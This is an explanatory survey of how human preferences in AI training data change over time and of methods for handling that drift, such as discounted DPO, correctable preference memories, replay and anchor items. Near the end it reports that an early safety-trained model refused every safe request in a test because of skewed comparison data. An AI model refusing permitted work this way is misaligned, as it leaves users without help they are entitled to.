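The researchers measured each person's instability, meaning how often her answer to a repeated choice differed from her most common answer. If she saw a pair of patients ten times and chose the first patient eight times, her instability was 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the choice. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly split between the two.

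An instability of 20% is higher than it sounds, because the measure counts only departures from the more common answer. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 34% over six showings, so people facing the hardest choices were more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing. The figure combines repeats within one session with repeats days apart, so it includes ordinary inconsistency as well as any change of mind.

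A second measure comes closer to capturing change. For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted her choices from the facts about the patients. They then checked how often her models from different sessions made the same prediction for 10,000 random pairs of patients, after correcting for chance:

stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

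If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, the stability is 0.6. A model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise, so models from two sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person's views stayed the same. The imprecision should not grow with the number of days between sessions, but the disagreement did. The correlation between stability and the number of days was weak (−0.12), so most of the instability had little to do with time.

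The researchers divided people at the median of each measure, which produced four types.

| Answers to repeated choices | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and on fewer as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more facts, then also narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many facts in much the same way |
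| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many facts and kept changing their importance |

The table shows that different ways of deciding can come with similar amounts of instability. The four groups aren't evidence that people fall into four natural kinds, because splitting any population at the median would produce groups like these.

The people with unstable answers and unstable models were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network with a Bradley–Terry loss on 80% of a person's choices and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 0.16 higher for this group than for the most stable one. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 0.05. A person who chooses at random is also hard to predict, so higher error alone is not evidence of changing preferences. Models trained on one session and tested on later ones provide better evidence.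 For the least stable group, the error grew with the distance from the training session for three of the four training sessions.

### Reflection and fatigue can produce the same choices

Many of the participants based their decisions on fewer facts as the sessions went on. For example, a participant might at first weigh children, waiting time, drinking and years of life gained, but by the fifth session consider only years of life gained. She may have thought the problem over and concluded that nothing else should matter, or she may be tired of the survey and using the quickest rule that seems respectable.

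Her choices are the same whether she reflected or was tired. Another hundred choices would show more exactly which rule she now uses, but not why she uses it. A developer needs to know why before deciding what to do, because her later choices express her considered view if she reflected, but her earlier ones do if she was tired.

Response times don't establish whether people change their answers because they are careless. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer were slightly less consistent, even after accounting for how difficult they found the choice. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the changes came from carelessness. However, the group with unstable answers and unstable models responded faster than the group with unstable answers and stable models. A slow answer may come from careful thought, real uncertainty or distraction.

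The researchers conclude that developers must collect people's reasons as well as their choices. A developer could ask the woman why she ignores waiting time, or show her two conflicting choices and ask which one she stands by. Her explanation would be imperfect evidence because people can invent reasons afterwards. An experiment could provide more evidence by giving some people a short session after a rest and others a long session. If people in the short sessions don't use the simple rule, fatigue is the more likely cause.

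Sometimes people change a judgment because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks a user to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and again after a related event. For example, someone who asked for travel advice might receive the second request when a booking confirmation arrives by email. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of 182 conversations.

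Their ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said that they had checked other sources or seen how the advice worked out, and did not attribute the change to time alone. Such a person may still want a trustworthy answer, but now knows that she didn't get one. The later rating is clearly better to train on. With only eight people, however, the result is only suggestive. The change in trust was narrowly significant by the usual standard (p = 0.045), but trust was one of six qualities they rated. Testing six unrelated qualities would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time.

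Raters also reverse some of their choices when nothing has happened to change their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Similar figures after a year would therefore not be evidence that preferences had drifted.

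### Criteria that change while people grade

Standards can also change within an hour, because people discover what they want by looking at examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine professionals who build products with language models. Most worked on a task in which a model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. In sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, the participants graded some outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for automatic tests of the rest.

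The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they could only find those criteria by grading. The researchers call the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them first rejected any output that included a word that was not a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the words were proper nouns.

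If a person relaxes a rule in this way and doesn't return to her earlier grades, the same output can be labeled "bad" near the start of the dataset and "good" near the end. One participant avoided this inconsistency by twice giving a bad grade to an output he did not consider bad, because he wanted to match his earlier grades. Those grades no longer expressed his opinion. A test that repeated old items could miss a change of opinion like his.

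Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time. Participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so a new model with new faults could lead them to change their criteria again. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they see more of their students' mistakes. The sessions were too short to test the idea, and only three participants went back for a second round of criteria and tests.

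Paid raters usually have less freedom than these professionals because they follow somebody else's instructions. But the people who write the instructions also learn from examples. When a new model stops making factual errors but starts padding its answers, the writers may add a rule against padding, which can change raters' judgments even if their own tastes have stayed the same.

### Strain as a possible cause of drift

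In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who work under stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis, but have no direct evidence that it has happened to raters who compare AI answers. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Some of them may work for the same contractors as preference raters, but public sources don't show how many do both jobs.

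Their calculation shows why such an effect would matter if it existed. Let f be the share of judgments that raters make in the altered state, and δ the change in the probability that they choose the comforting answer. If p₀ is the probability without any strain, the dataset shows

p = p₀ + f × δ

Suppose that p₀ is 0.50, that 20% of judgments come from raters under strain, and that strain raises the probability by 0.15. The comforting answer then wins 53% of votes. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not remove the extra three points, because the errors all favor the comforting answer. With β = 0.1, those three points are enough to move a language model from writing the comforting answer half the time to writing it about 77% of the time. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

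The hypothesis makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with the amount of distressing material she has read. The others concern trained models:

- The comforting style should be strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weak for factual questions.
- Models trained with raters under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
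- Affected models should give more comfort for each piece of practical advice.
- They should be less likely to refuse when a request falls between emotional support and a safety risk.

Testing the first prediction requires each rater's history, which only companies have. The hypothesis would be supported if raters' judgments still drift after accounting for the topic, the model version and the rating instructions, and if that drift follows exposure to distressing material. It becomes less likely if judgments stay stable after the same adjustments or never change within a session.

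Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of models that outsiders can use, with 200 prompts divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times, and software would measure features such as how early the answer offers comfort. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It can show whether the software measures these features reliably, but not whether raters' strain caused them, because much of that model's preference data came from GPT-4o's judgments. Even in a model trained on human ratings, a company's decision to make its chatbot warmer could produce the same style. A controlled experiment that varied the raters' working conditions would be much more informative.

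### How much of the evidence covers years

Very little of this evidence covers more than a few weeks. Shankar and colleagues observed people for about an hour, the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were three days apart, and the kidney and browser studies lasted two weeks. The human dataset in HorizonBench, a benchmark for changing preferences, covers 13 weeks. Only the Arena log is longer, at 15 months, but it combines many voters and pairs of models that each appeared for a much shorter time.

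None of these studies had the same people judge the same answers over several years. The short studies show that judgments can change quickly, but not how many comparisons from 2022 would come out differently today. Extending the short trends wouldn't give a reliable estimate either. At 1.71 points a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on an unchanged pair of models would rise from 17% to 100% in about four years, so the rise must slow at some point. The Arena data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether it has slowed since then.

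## Learning from old and new preferences together

When preferences change, a developer can train on every judgment in the dataset or only on the recent ones. Old judgments may be wrong by now, but discarding them can leave too few to learn from.

Suppose a developer has 100 votes on whether short or long answers are better, and only the last ten are recent. If 60% of people have preferred short answers all along, the 100 votes will favour long answers only about 2% of the time. The ten recent votes alone will favour long answers 17% of the time and tie another 20%, so the old votes are worth keeping. But if only 40% of people preferred short answers when the first 90 votes came in, and 60% do now, the 100 votes will favour long answers about 94% of the time. The developer has to decide whether to use the old votes before knowing whether preferences have changed.

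### Windows, discounts and dates

If each judgment has a date, a developer can use it in several ways:

- A *sliding window* keeps only the judgments from a recent period, such as the last twelve months. A judgment counts fully on its last day in the window and not at all the day after.
- *Gradual discounting* keeps every judgment but gives it less weight as it ages.
- *Adding the date to the prompt* keeps every judgment at full weight. The model can learn how preferences depend on the date, and the developer then gives it today's date. In principle it could learn that people's taste in length has changed while their view of factual errors has not. But it has to discover this from the data, then apply it to a date for which it has seen no judgments.

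Son and colleagues compared all three in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their own method, non-stationary DPO, uses gradual discounting.

### Non-stationary DPO

The method starts from a Bradley–Terry model in which scores can change over time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

If the short answer scored 0.41 below the long one two years ago and scores 0.41 above it now, the model predicts that 40% of raters chose the short answer then and 60% choose it now.

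Fitting a separate scoring function for every date would take far too much data. Non-stationary DPO estimates only today's function and treats older judgments as weaker evidence about it. If the present is time step T, a judgment from step t adds this to the loss:

loss = −γ^(T−t−1) · ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

This is the ordinary DPO loss multiplied by a weight that depends on a constant γ between 0 and 1. The newest judgments, from step T−1, have a weight of 1, those from the step before have γ, and those from the step before that have γ². As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The weight scales each judgment's gradient, so an old judgment still pushes the model in the same direction, but less strongly.

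With γ = 0.95, a judgment's weight halves about every 13.5 steps, or about every three months if a step is a week. Over 100 steps with the same number of judgments in each, the oldest judgments have 0.6% of the weight of the newest. Judgments from the last 20 steps make up 20% of the data but about 65% of the total weight.

The table shows what this means when everyone's preferences change on a single date.

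| Steps since the change | Share of judgments made since | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 93% |
| 35 | 35% | 84% |
| 20 | 20% | 65% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |

Suppose every rater chose the long answer before the change and the short one after it. Ten steps after the change, a model fitted to the discounted votes and ordinary DPO both still favor the long answer. After 20 steps, the discounted model gives the short answer a 65% chance of winning, while ordinary DPO gives it 20%. The discounted model now picks the right winner, but its prediction is still far from the true figure of 100%.

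A smaller γ would adapt faster but make less use of the data. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For γ = 0.95 and 100 steps, it is equivalent to about 39 steps of judgments, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would be about as informative as 3,900 with equal weights.

### How quickly the error shrinks

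Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's *regret*, which is the difference in average score, under today's scoring function, between the best policy and the trained one. With n judgments, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

d · √B · n^(−1/4)

Here d is the number of features that determine an answer's score, and B is a limit on how far people's weights on those features move in total over the whole period. The proof makes several assumptions:

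- The policy's preference for an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model whose features change during training does not meet this condition.
- The features and weights have a maximum size, and the weights sum to zero, so that only one set of weights fits each set of preferences.
- The developer knows B, though not when or how the preferences move.
- The starting model writes varied enough answers to reveal how people value every feature.
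- The number of judgments per time step stays between a fixed minimum and maximum.

The proof also sets γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), so more drift means faster discounting. In the researchers' simplest simulation, eight weights (d) moved a total distance of about 3.14 (B) over 100 steps (T), which gives a γ of about 0.94.

Standard methods for fixed preferences have a bound of order n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many judgments. Halving the bound for non-stationary DPO, which is of order n^(−1/4), takes sixteen times as many. Drift may not explain all of the difference, because an earlier analysis of DPO with fixed preferences and randomly flipped labels also produced a bound of order n^(−1/4).

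The bound shrinks only if the total drift, B, grows slowly enough. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B and n both grow in proportion to the length of the period. The bound then grows with n^(1/4), so collecting judgments for longer does not improve the guarantee, because older judgments go out of date as new ones arrive.

### Tests with artificial drift

In the simplest simulation, prompts were lists of four numbers and there were 16 possible answers. Simulated preferences stayed fixed for 33 time steps, shifted gradually over the next 33, then stayed fixed again, with 20 judgments per time step. Discounting and sliding windows both clearly beat ordinary DPO. The best window was 33 time steps long, about as long as the final preferences had been stable. It reached nearly the same accuracy as discounting but needed more training steps. A window of 10 time steps slowed training further,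 while windows longer than 33 included conflicting judgments and lowered accuracy.

Discounting was easier to tune because its accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. That would be its main advantage in practice, since developers seldom know how long preferences have been stable.

The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open language model from Meta, on three datasets.

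| Dataset | Old preferences | New preferences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Answers from the United States | Answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual |
| UltraFeedback | Choices of one reward model | Choices of another reward model | Sudden |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | A helpfulness score | A safety score | Sudden or gradual |

On the survey questions, non-stationary DPO picked the answer that fitted the new preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped, possibly because each step had only about 100 examples and the test used a step that never appeared in training. A larger model might make better use of dates, but the researchers did not test one.

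Non-stationary DPO outperformed ordinary DPO most, by up to about 20 points, when preferences on most of the pairs had changed suddenly and recently. In that case, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences. When preferences changed gradually on the harmlessness prompts, the gap was over 10 points. When preferences did not change, non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback.

None of these tests involved real drift. Son and colleagues assigned the dates themselves and took the choices from reward models or survey percentages. For sudden changes on the harmlessness prompts, they also set γ using the date of the change, which a developer with real data would not usually know. For a change at step 81, their formula gives a γ of about 0.76, which leaves less than 1% of the total weight on outdated judgments. The tests also measured only how well the trained models ranked existing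 pairs of answers, not the quality of the answers they wrote.

Discounting also weakens old judgments that still hold. Suppose a company collected 500 comparisons about self-harm at step 10 and none since. With γ = 0.95, each now has about 1% of the weight of a new comparison, so all 500 together count about as much as five new ones, even if people still agree with all of them. The UltraFeedback test without drift would not reveal this problem, because its dates were random and every topic could appear among the recent examples.

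Using a single γ means assuming that all judgments go out of date at the same rate. A developer could instead discount judgments of tone quickly and judgments of factual accuracy slowly or not at all. This requires labels for what each judgment was about and some evidence of which preferences have changed.

### When one person's preferences change

Discounting suits a company that wants one model to follow its users as a group. But when an assistant talks to the same person for months, that person's preferences may change after an event that affects nobody else. To measure how often this happens, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks for *HorizonBench* and collected 83,024 ratings. At each survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about matters such as food, risk and working style. They also described a new experience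 they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect.

The researchers had complete ratings for 470 planned events that took place or were under way by the next survey. After 17.5% of these events, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. The share rises to 45.7% if the threshold is two points and falls to 6.6% if it is four.

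Some of these ratings would probably have changed even without the event, since people give somewhat different answers when asked twice. The calculation leaves out delayed and cancelled events, which could have served as a comparison. Of the participants, 86.9% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble paid raters more than typical chatbot users.

Li and colleagues used these figures to simulate 360 users, each with a six-month chat history about as long as a 400-page book. Language models wrote the conversations. When an event changes a simulated user's preferences, the user mentions the event but not the new preferences, though the user may express them in later conversations.

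One of the users owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she finds comfort in stories, but by November, after a fire at the restaurant and a national award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model has to choose among five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, and another is a story that would have suited her in September.

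The benchmark contains 4,245 such questions, 59% of which involve a changed preference. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Scores can fall below that rate because the researchers kept only questions that five language models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history.

When they answered wrongly, all 25 models picked the outdated preference more than 25% of the time, the rate expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The average was 29.2%. The models were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points.

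These effects are small, and the first depends on which language model wrote the history. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors when OpenAI's o3 wrote the conversations, compared with 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Almost all of the excess comes from the o3 histories, which supply less than a quarter of the questions. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences was similar whichever model wrote the history. Since the tested models also got most of the unchanged preferences wrong, outdated beliefs explain only a small part of their errors.

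### Finding the evidence of a change

The length of the histories does not fully explain the models' difficulty. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the conversations that showed the old preference, the event and any later sign of the new preference.

| Material given to the model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
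| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing irrelevant material did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change helped a great deal. The models could use a new preference once it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the event.

Some of the questions may not have a clear answer. For 60 questions, three people read the old preference and the user's messages about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. A majority picked the intended one on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 42 questions (70%). Given the full history, the 25 models still answered only 29.9% of those 42 questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% on them and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%, but 42 questions is a small sample.

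Showing the model only recent messages, the equivalent of a short sliding window, also worked badly. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.8% with only the ten most recent messages. Searching the history for messages similar to the question did no better, at 40% to 42%. A message about a fire at a restaurant has few words in common with a request for confidence before a debate, so a similarity search tends to miss it.

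### Preference memories that users can correct

A system can avoid much of this guesswork if the user tells it when it has made a mistake. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe such a system, called PAHF. It stores each user's preferences as short written notes and handles a request in three steps:

1. It looks for relevant notes. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the system asks the user a question and stores the answer.
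2. It acts on the request, the notes and the user's answer.
3. If the user corrects the action, a language model checks whether the correction contains a preference worth storing. If a similar note already exists, an updated note replaces it. Otherwise, the system adds a new one.

For example, Kate asks a household robot for a drink. It asks what she likes, and she says Coke. The next day she is tired and the robot brings Coke again, so she tells it that she prefers tea when she is tired. Later it brings her tea when she is tired, but she now wants coffee, so she corrects it again and it updates its note of her preferences.

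The robot can't catch this last kind of mistake by asking questions before it acts, because it has a clear note about tea and the request doesn't look ambiguous. Liang and colleagues prove that without corrections, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, even if preferences change only once. With corrections, there is at most one mistake per change. The proof assumes that every correction reveals the right action and that a single update fixes the memory.

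Questions are still useful for preferences the system has never encountered. If each question has three equally likely answers, two questions narrow nine possibilities down to one. After that, asking again would only annoy the user unless their preferences have changed.

The researchers tested the system with 40 simulated users who gave it household tasks and 20 who shopped online. The system learned their preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences, let the system learn again and gave it a second test. The table shows how many tasks the system completed correctly.

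| System | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory with questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory with corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory with both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, a memory without corrections did worse after the change than no memory at all. Confident notes about old preferences led the system to the wrong object, and it rarely asked for help. The same memory improved in the shopping test, so outdated notes do not always do this much damage. Corrections provided most of the benefit in both tests. Adding questions made little difference to the final household result but reduced mistakes during learning.

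Real users would be less helpful than these simulated ones, who responded to each mistake with relevant feedback. A real person may drink the tea without complaining, so the outdated note will stay. The HorizonBench users also leave the model to infer the change, and the two models that wrote their own notes scored lower with them than when they read the conversations directly.

Replacing a note can also destroy information. If Kate asks for coffee during one difficult week, the system may overwrite a preference for tea that she will return to. Keeping the old note with its date would let the system restore it later, or ask whether the change was temporary.

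### Inferring current preferences from examples

Notes record what a user says about her preferences, but a reward model can also infer them from her recent choices if it has learned to use examples in its prompt. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model on the choices of many people, then give it several choices by someone new and have it predict another. The model's weights do not change, so a developer can update its predictions for a user by replacing old examples with new ones, which amounts to a sliding window for one person.

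Sun and colleagues prove that a simple version of such a model cannot learn every new person's preferences from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Score each choice as +1 for answer A and −1 for answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average choice is

average choice = tanh( (r(A) − r(B)) / 2 )

The tanh function flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 1 gives an average of 0.46 and a gap of 4 gives 0.96, so a preference four times as strong looks only about twice as strong. The simple model can scale or combine these averages by fixed amounts, but it cannot correct for this flattening.

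This can lead to wrong predictions. For example, a user might give accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1. In each of her example choices, the options differ by one unit in one of these features, and the simple model infers weights of about 2.1 and 1. She then compares two answers, the first with one more unit of accuracy and three fewer units of brevity than the second. Her true weights favour the first answer by 4 − 3 = 1, but the inferred weights favour the second by 3 − 2.1 = 0.9.

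The researchers' remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, a person accumulates evidence until she reaches a threshold, and she gets there faster when one option is clearly better. In suitable units of time, this gives

r(A) − r(B) = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

When the gap is 4, the average choice is 0.96 and the average time is 0.12, and the formula recovers 4. When the gap is 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, and the formula recovers 1.

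In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar preferences from 69.4% to 87.5% but slightly lowered it on familiar ones, from 92.5% to 90.5%. In data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for people outside the training group from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices. With 4 examples, the gain was 2.4 points.

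The proof applies only to a model with a single simplified layer, so it does not show that response times are necessary in general. A more capable model could learn to undo the curve. Ordinary logistic regression already recovers the strength of a preference from repeated choices, because it uses the Bradley–Terry formula directly.

Response times may also be less informative for chatbot answers than for snacks, because the length of an answer affects how long people take to choose. The experiments tested new people rather than one person whose preferences had changed. If a user's examples include choices from before and after a change, the model still has to infer which ones reflect the user's current preferences.

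### Forgetting when training continues

Notes and examples leave the model's weights unchanged. When preferences change across most users, a developer may want to retrain the model. The cheapest way is to continue training the current model on new judgments. This can damage what the model learned earlier, even on topics the new judgments don't cover. Researchers call this damage *catastrophic forgetting*.

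Suppose a reward model's preference for long answers has a part that applies to every prompt, with a value of 1, and separate parts for medical questions and casual chat, with values of 1 and 0. The score gap in favour of a long answer is then

- for medical questions: 1 + 1 = 2, so the long answer has an 88% chance of winning
- for casual chat: 1 + 0 = 1, so the long answer has a 73% chance of winning

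New raters judge only casual chat, and 27% of them choose the long answer. To match this, the gap for chat has to fall from 1 to −1. Training changes the shared part and the chat part equally, so each falls by 1. The gap for medical questions then drops from 2 to 1, even though the new raters judged no medical answers, and the predicted chance that raters choose the long answer to a medical question falls from 88% to 73%.

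Discounting cannot prevent this if the developer has left all the old comparisons out of training. A common remedy is *replay*, which mixes some of the old data into the new. If the developer also includes old medical comparisons, training can fit both sets of votes. The shared part falls to 0.33, the medical part rises to 1.67 and the chat part falls to −1.33. The gap is then 2 for medical questions, as before, and −1 for chat.

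Ouyang and colleagues encountered forgetting when they trained InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning against the reward model made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tests. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text reduced the declines on all of those tests, and the model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well. It lowered the reward model's score much more and never fully restored performance on the reading tests.

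That experiment measured lost skills, and it replayed ordinary text rather than old preference judgments. It supports replay as a general method, but replaying preferences is harder because an old comparison may no longer reflect what people want, whereas GPT-3's training text was as useful for reading comprehension after RLHF as before it. If opinions on medical answers had also changed, replaying the old comparisons would have preserved a preference that people no longer hold. A developer can't tell whether opinions have changed from the age of the comparisons alone, so they need some recent judgments on medical answers before deciding what to replay.

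## How to design a preference dataset that can be updated

A developer can decide which old judgments to keep, discount or replay only if the dataset holds the information needed to test them. Most of that information is easy to save when a rater submits a judgment, and nobody can recover it afterwards. If a company stores only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, it cannot work out two years later which instructions the rater was following.

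### What to record with each judgment

A fuller record of the moon-landing comparison might show that rater 0412 judged the pair on 14 March 2026 under version 3 of the rating instructions. It would also name the model release that wrote both answers, show that the Apollo answer appeared on the left, and include the rater's reason for choosing the rocket story: "a six-year-old doesn't know what a spacecraft is".

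Each item helps to confirm or rule out one of the five causes of drift.

| If this is missing | The developer cannot tell |
|---|---|
| Date | whether verdicts changed at all, or how much to discount an old one |
| A code for the rater | whether people changed their minds or other people did the rating |
| The rater's country, age group and route of recruitment | whether a different mix of raters explains the change |
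| Version of the rating instructions | whether raters changed their taste or followed a new rule |
| Full text of the prompt | whether users began asking for different things |
| Both answers, and the model and settings behind them | whether better answers shifted the choice to other qualities |
| Every rater's own label | whether opinion moved or split |
| The rater's reason | whether she reflected, learned something or got tired |

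Suppose short answers win 60% of comparisons in spring and 50% in autumn. The developer can check whether the votes of raters who worked in both seasons also shifted. If they did, new raters don't fully explain the change. She can then compare only votes cast under the same version of the instructions, on similar prompts, with answers from the same model. If the shift remains, people have probably changed their minds.

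Averages can completely hide a change in raters' scores. If five raters all score an answer 3 out of 5 one year, and the next year give it 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the mean is 3 both times. Xu and colleagues note that the HelpSteer2 dataset originally contained only the mean of five raters' scores, but its publishers later released the individual scores. They also cite a 2025 analysis that found the developers of major models had virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

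Instructions can change several times within one project. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers judgments in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks to adjust the goals and method, and usually has to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. A single label such as "2026 contract" would merge judgments made under different rules, so the developer needs to label every judgment with the version of the instructions used and keep a copy of each version.

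Lambert also relays a question from the researcher John Schulman, who asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers to it. A rater may reward an answer for agreeing with views she expressed in her own prompt. If the dataset records who wrote each prompt, a developer can check for this by comparing ratings from people who wrote the prompt with ratings from people who didn't.

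### Whom to ask and what to show them

Following established practice in survey research, Xu and colleagues recommend that developers define the population the model will serve, set quotas for groups within it, and recruit through several channels to reach people a single channel would miss.

Even a well-balanced set of raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer a reply that draws on her faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the votes show which of the four raters like best, but not how many raters would have preferred a religious reply, or whether that number has changed two years later.

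*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this problem is. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked their favourite of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three of the four answers were designed to differ in their values. In some sets, they favoured religious tradition, secular reason or a balance of the two. Other sets contrasted self-expression with "survival" values, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers.

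People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular reason and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four answers from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and one with survival values 30% of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably produce more varied views, because a model can phrase the same view in many ways.

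The remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write all four answers together and have them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer reflecting survival values rose to 53%.

To test whether varied answers help training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge always choose the answer closer to one value, such as tradition. They then fine-tuned Llama models on these choices, and the judge compared the results with the same models before fine-tuning. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, did little better than chance. Those trained on varied answers from one model won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge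 labelled the data and scored the results, the experiment shows that models could learn the preference from the varied answers, but not that people would like the new models' answers more.

The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters, a separate group from the 15,000 people in the survey. The dataset keeps each rater's labels. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and raters explained their choice in 44% of all comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so the dataset can be used to see how opinion divides on the same answers. A developer could have people judge these prompts again later to see how opinion has changed.

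Varied answers let raters express a difference, but the difference may still be too weak to use. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not improve predictions on this dataset. Lambert advises developers to collect judgments on answers from the current family of models, because each model has its own writing habits. Variety can conflict with this advice, since an answer that a model writes only when told to be diverse may not be typical of it. For its opening prompts, Community Alignment handles this by showing three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary answer.

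Including too few examples of one kind of bad answer can also ruin safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI report that their first model trained on human safety comparisons refused every safe request in the test. These comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Just a third of those on safe requests included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers had to add refusals to the data by hand before training a second model.

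### Detecting change with anchor items

An anchor item is a prompt with two answers that raters compare again at intervals. The developer keeps the wording identical each time and randomizes which answer appears on the left. Because the text stays the same, a change in the votes cannot come from changes in users' prompts or in the quality of the answers.

When a company rewrites its instructions to raters, it needs to test the effect of that change separately. It can randomly assign half the raters to the old version and half to the new one during the same week. If A wins 60% of votes under the old version and 50% under the new one, the new instructions lowered A's win rate by about ten points.

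Some anchors should have an obvious winner, such as a pair where one answer gives the wrong year for the moon landing. If raters start choosing the wrong year, they are probably paying less attention. The developer can also test the reward model on the anchors, as long as the anchors are kept out of its training data. If the share of raters who prefer one answer in a pair falls from 60% to 50% but the reward model still predicts 60%, the model needs retraining.

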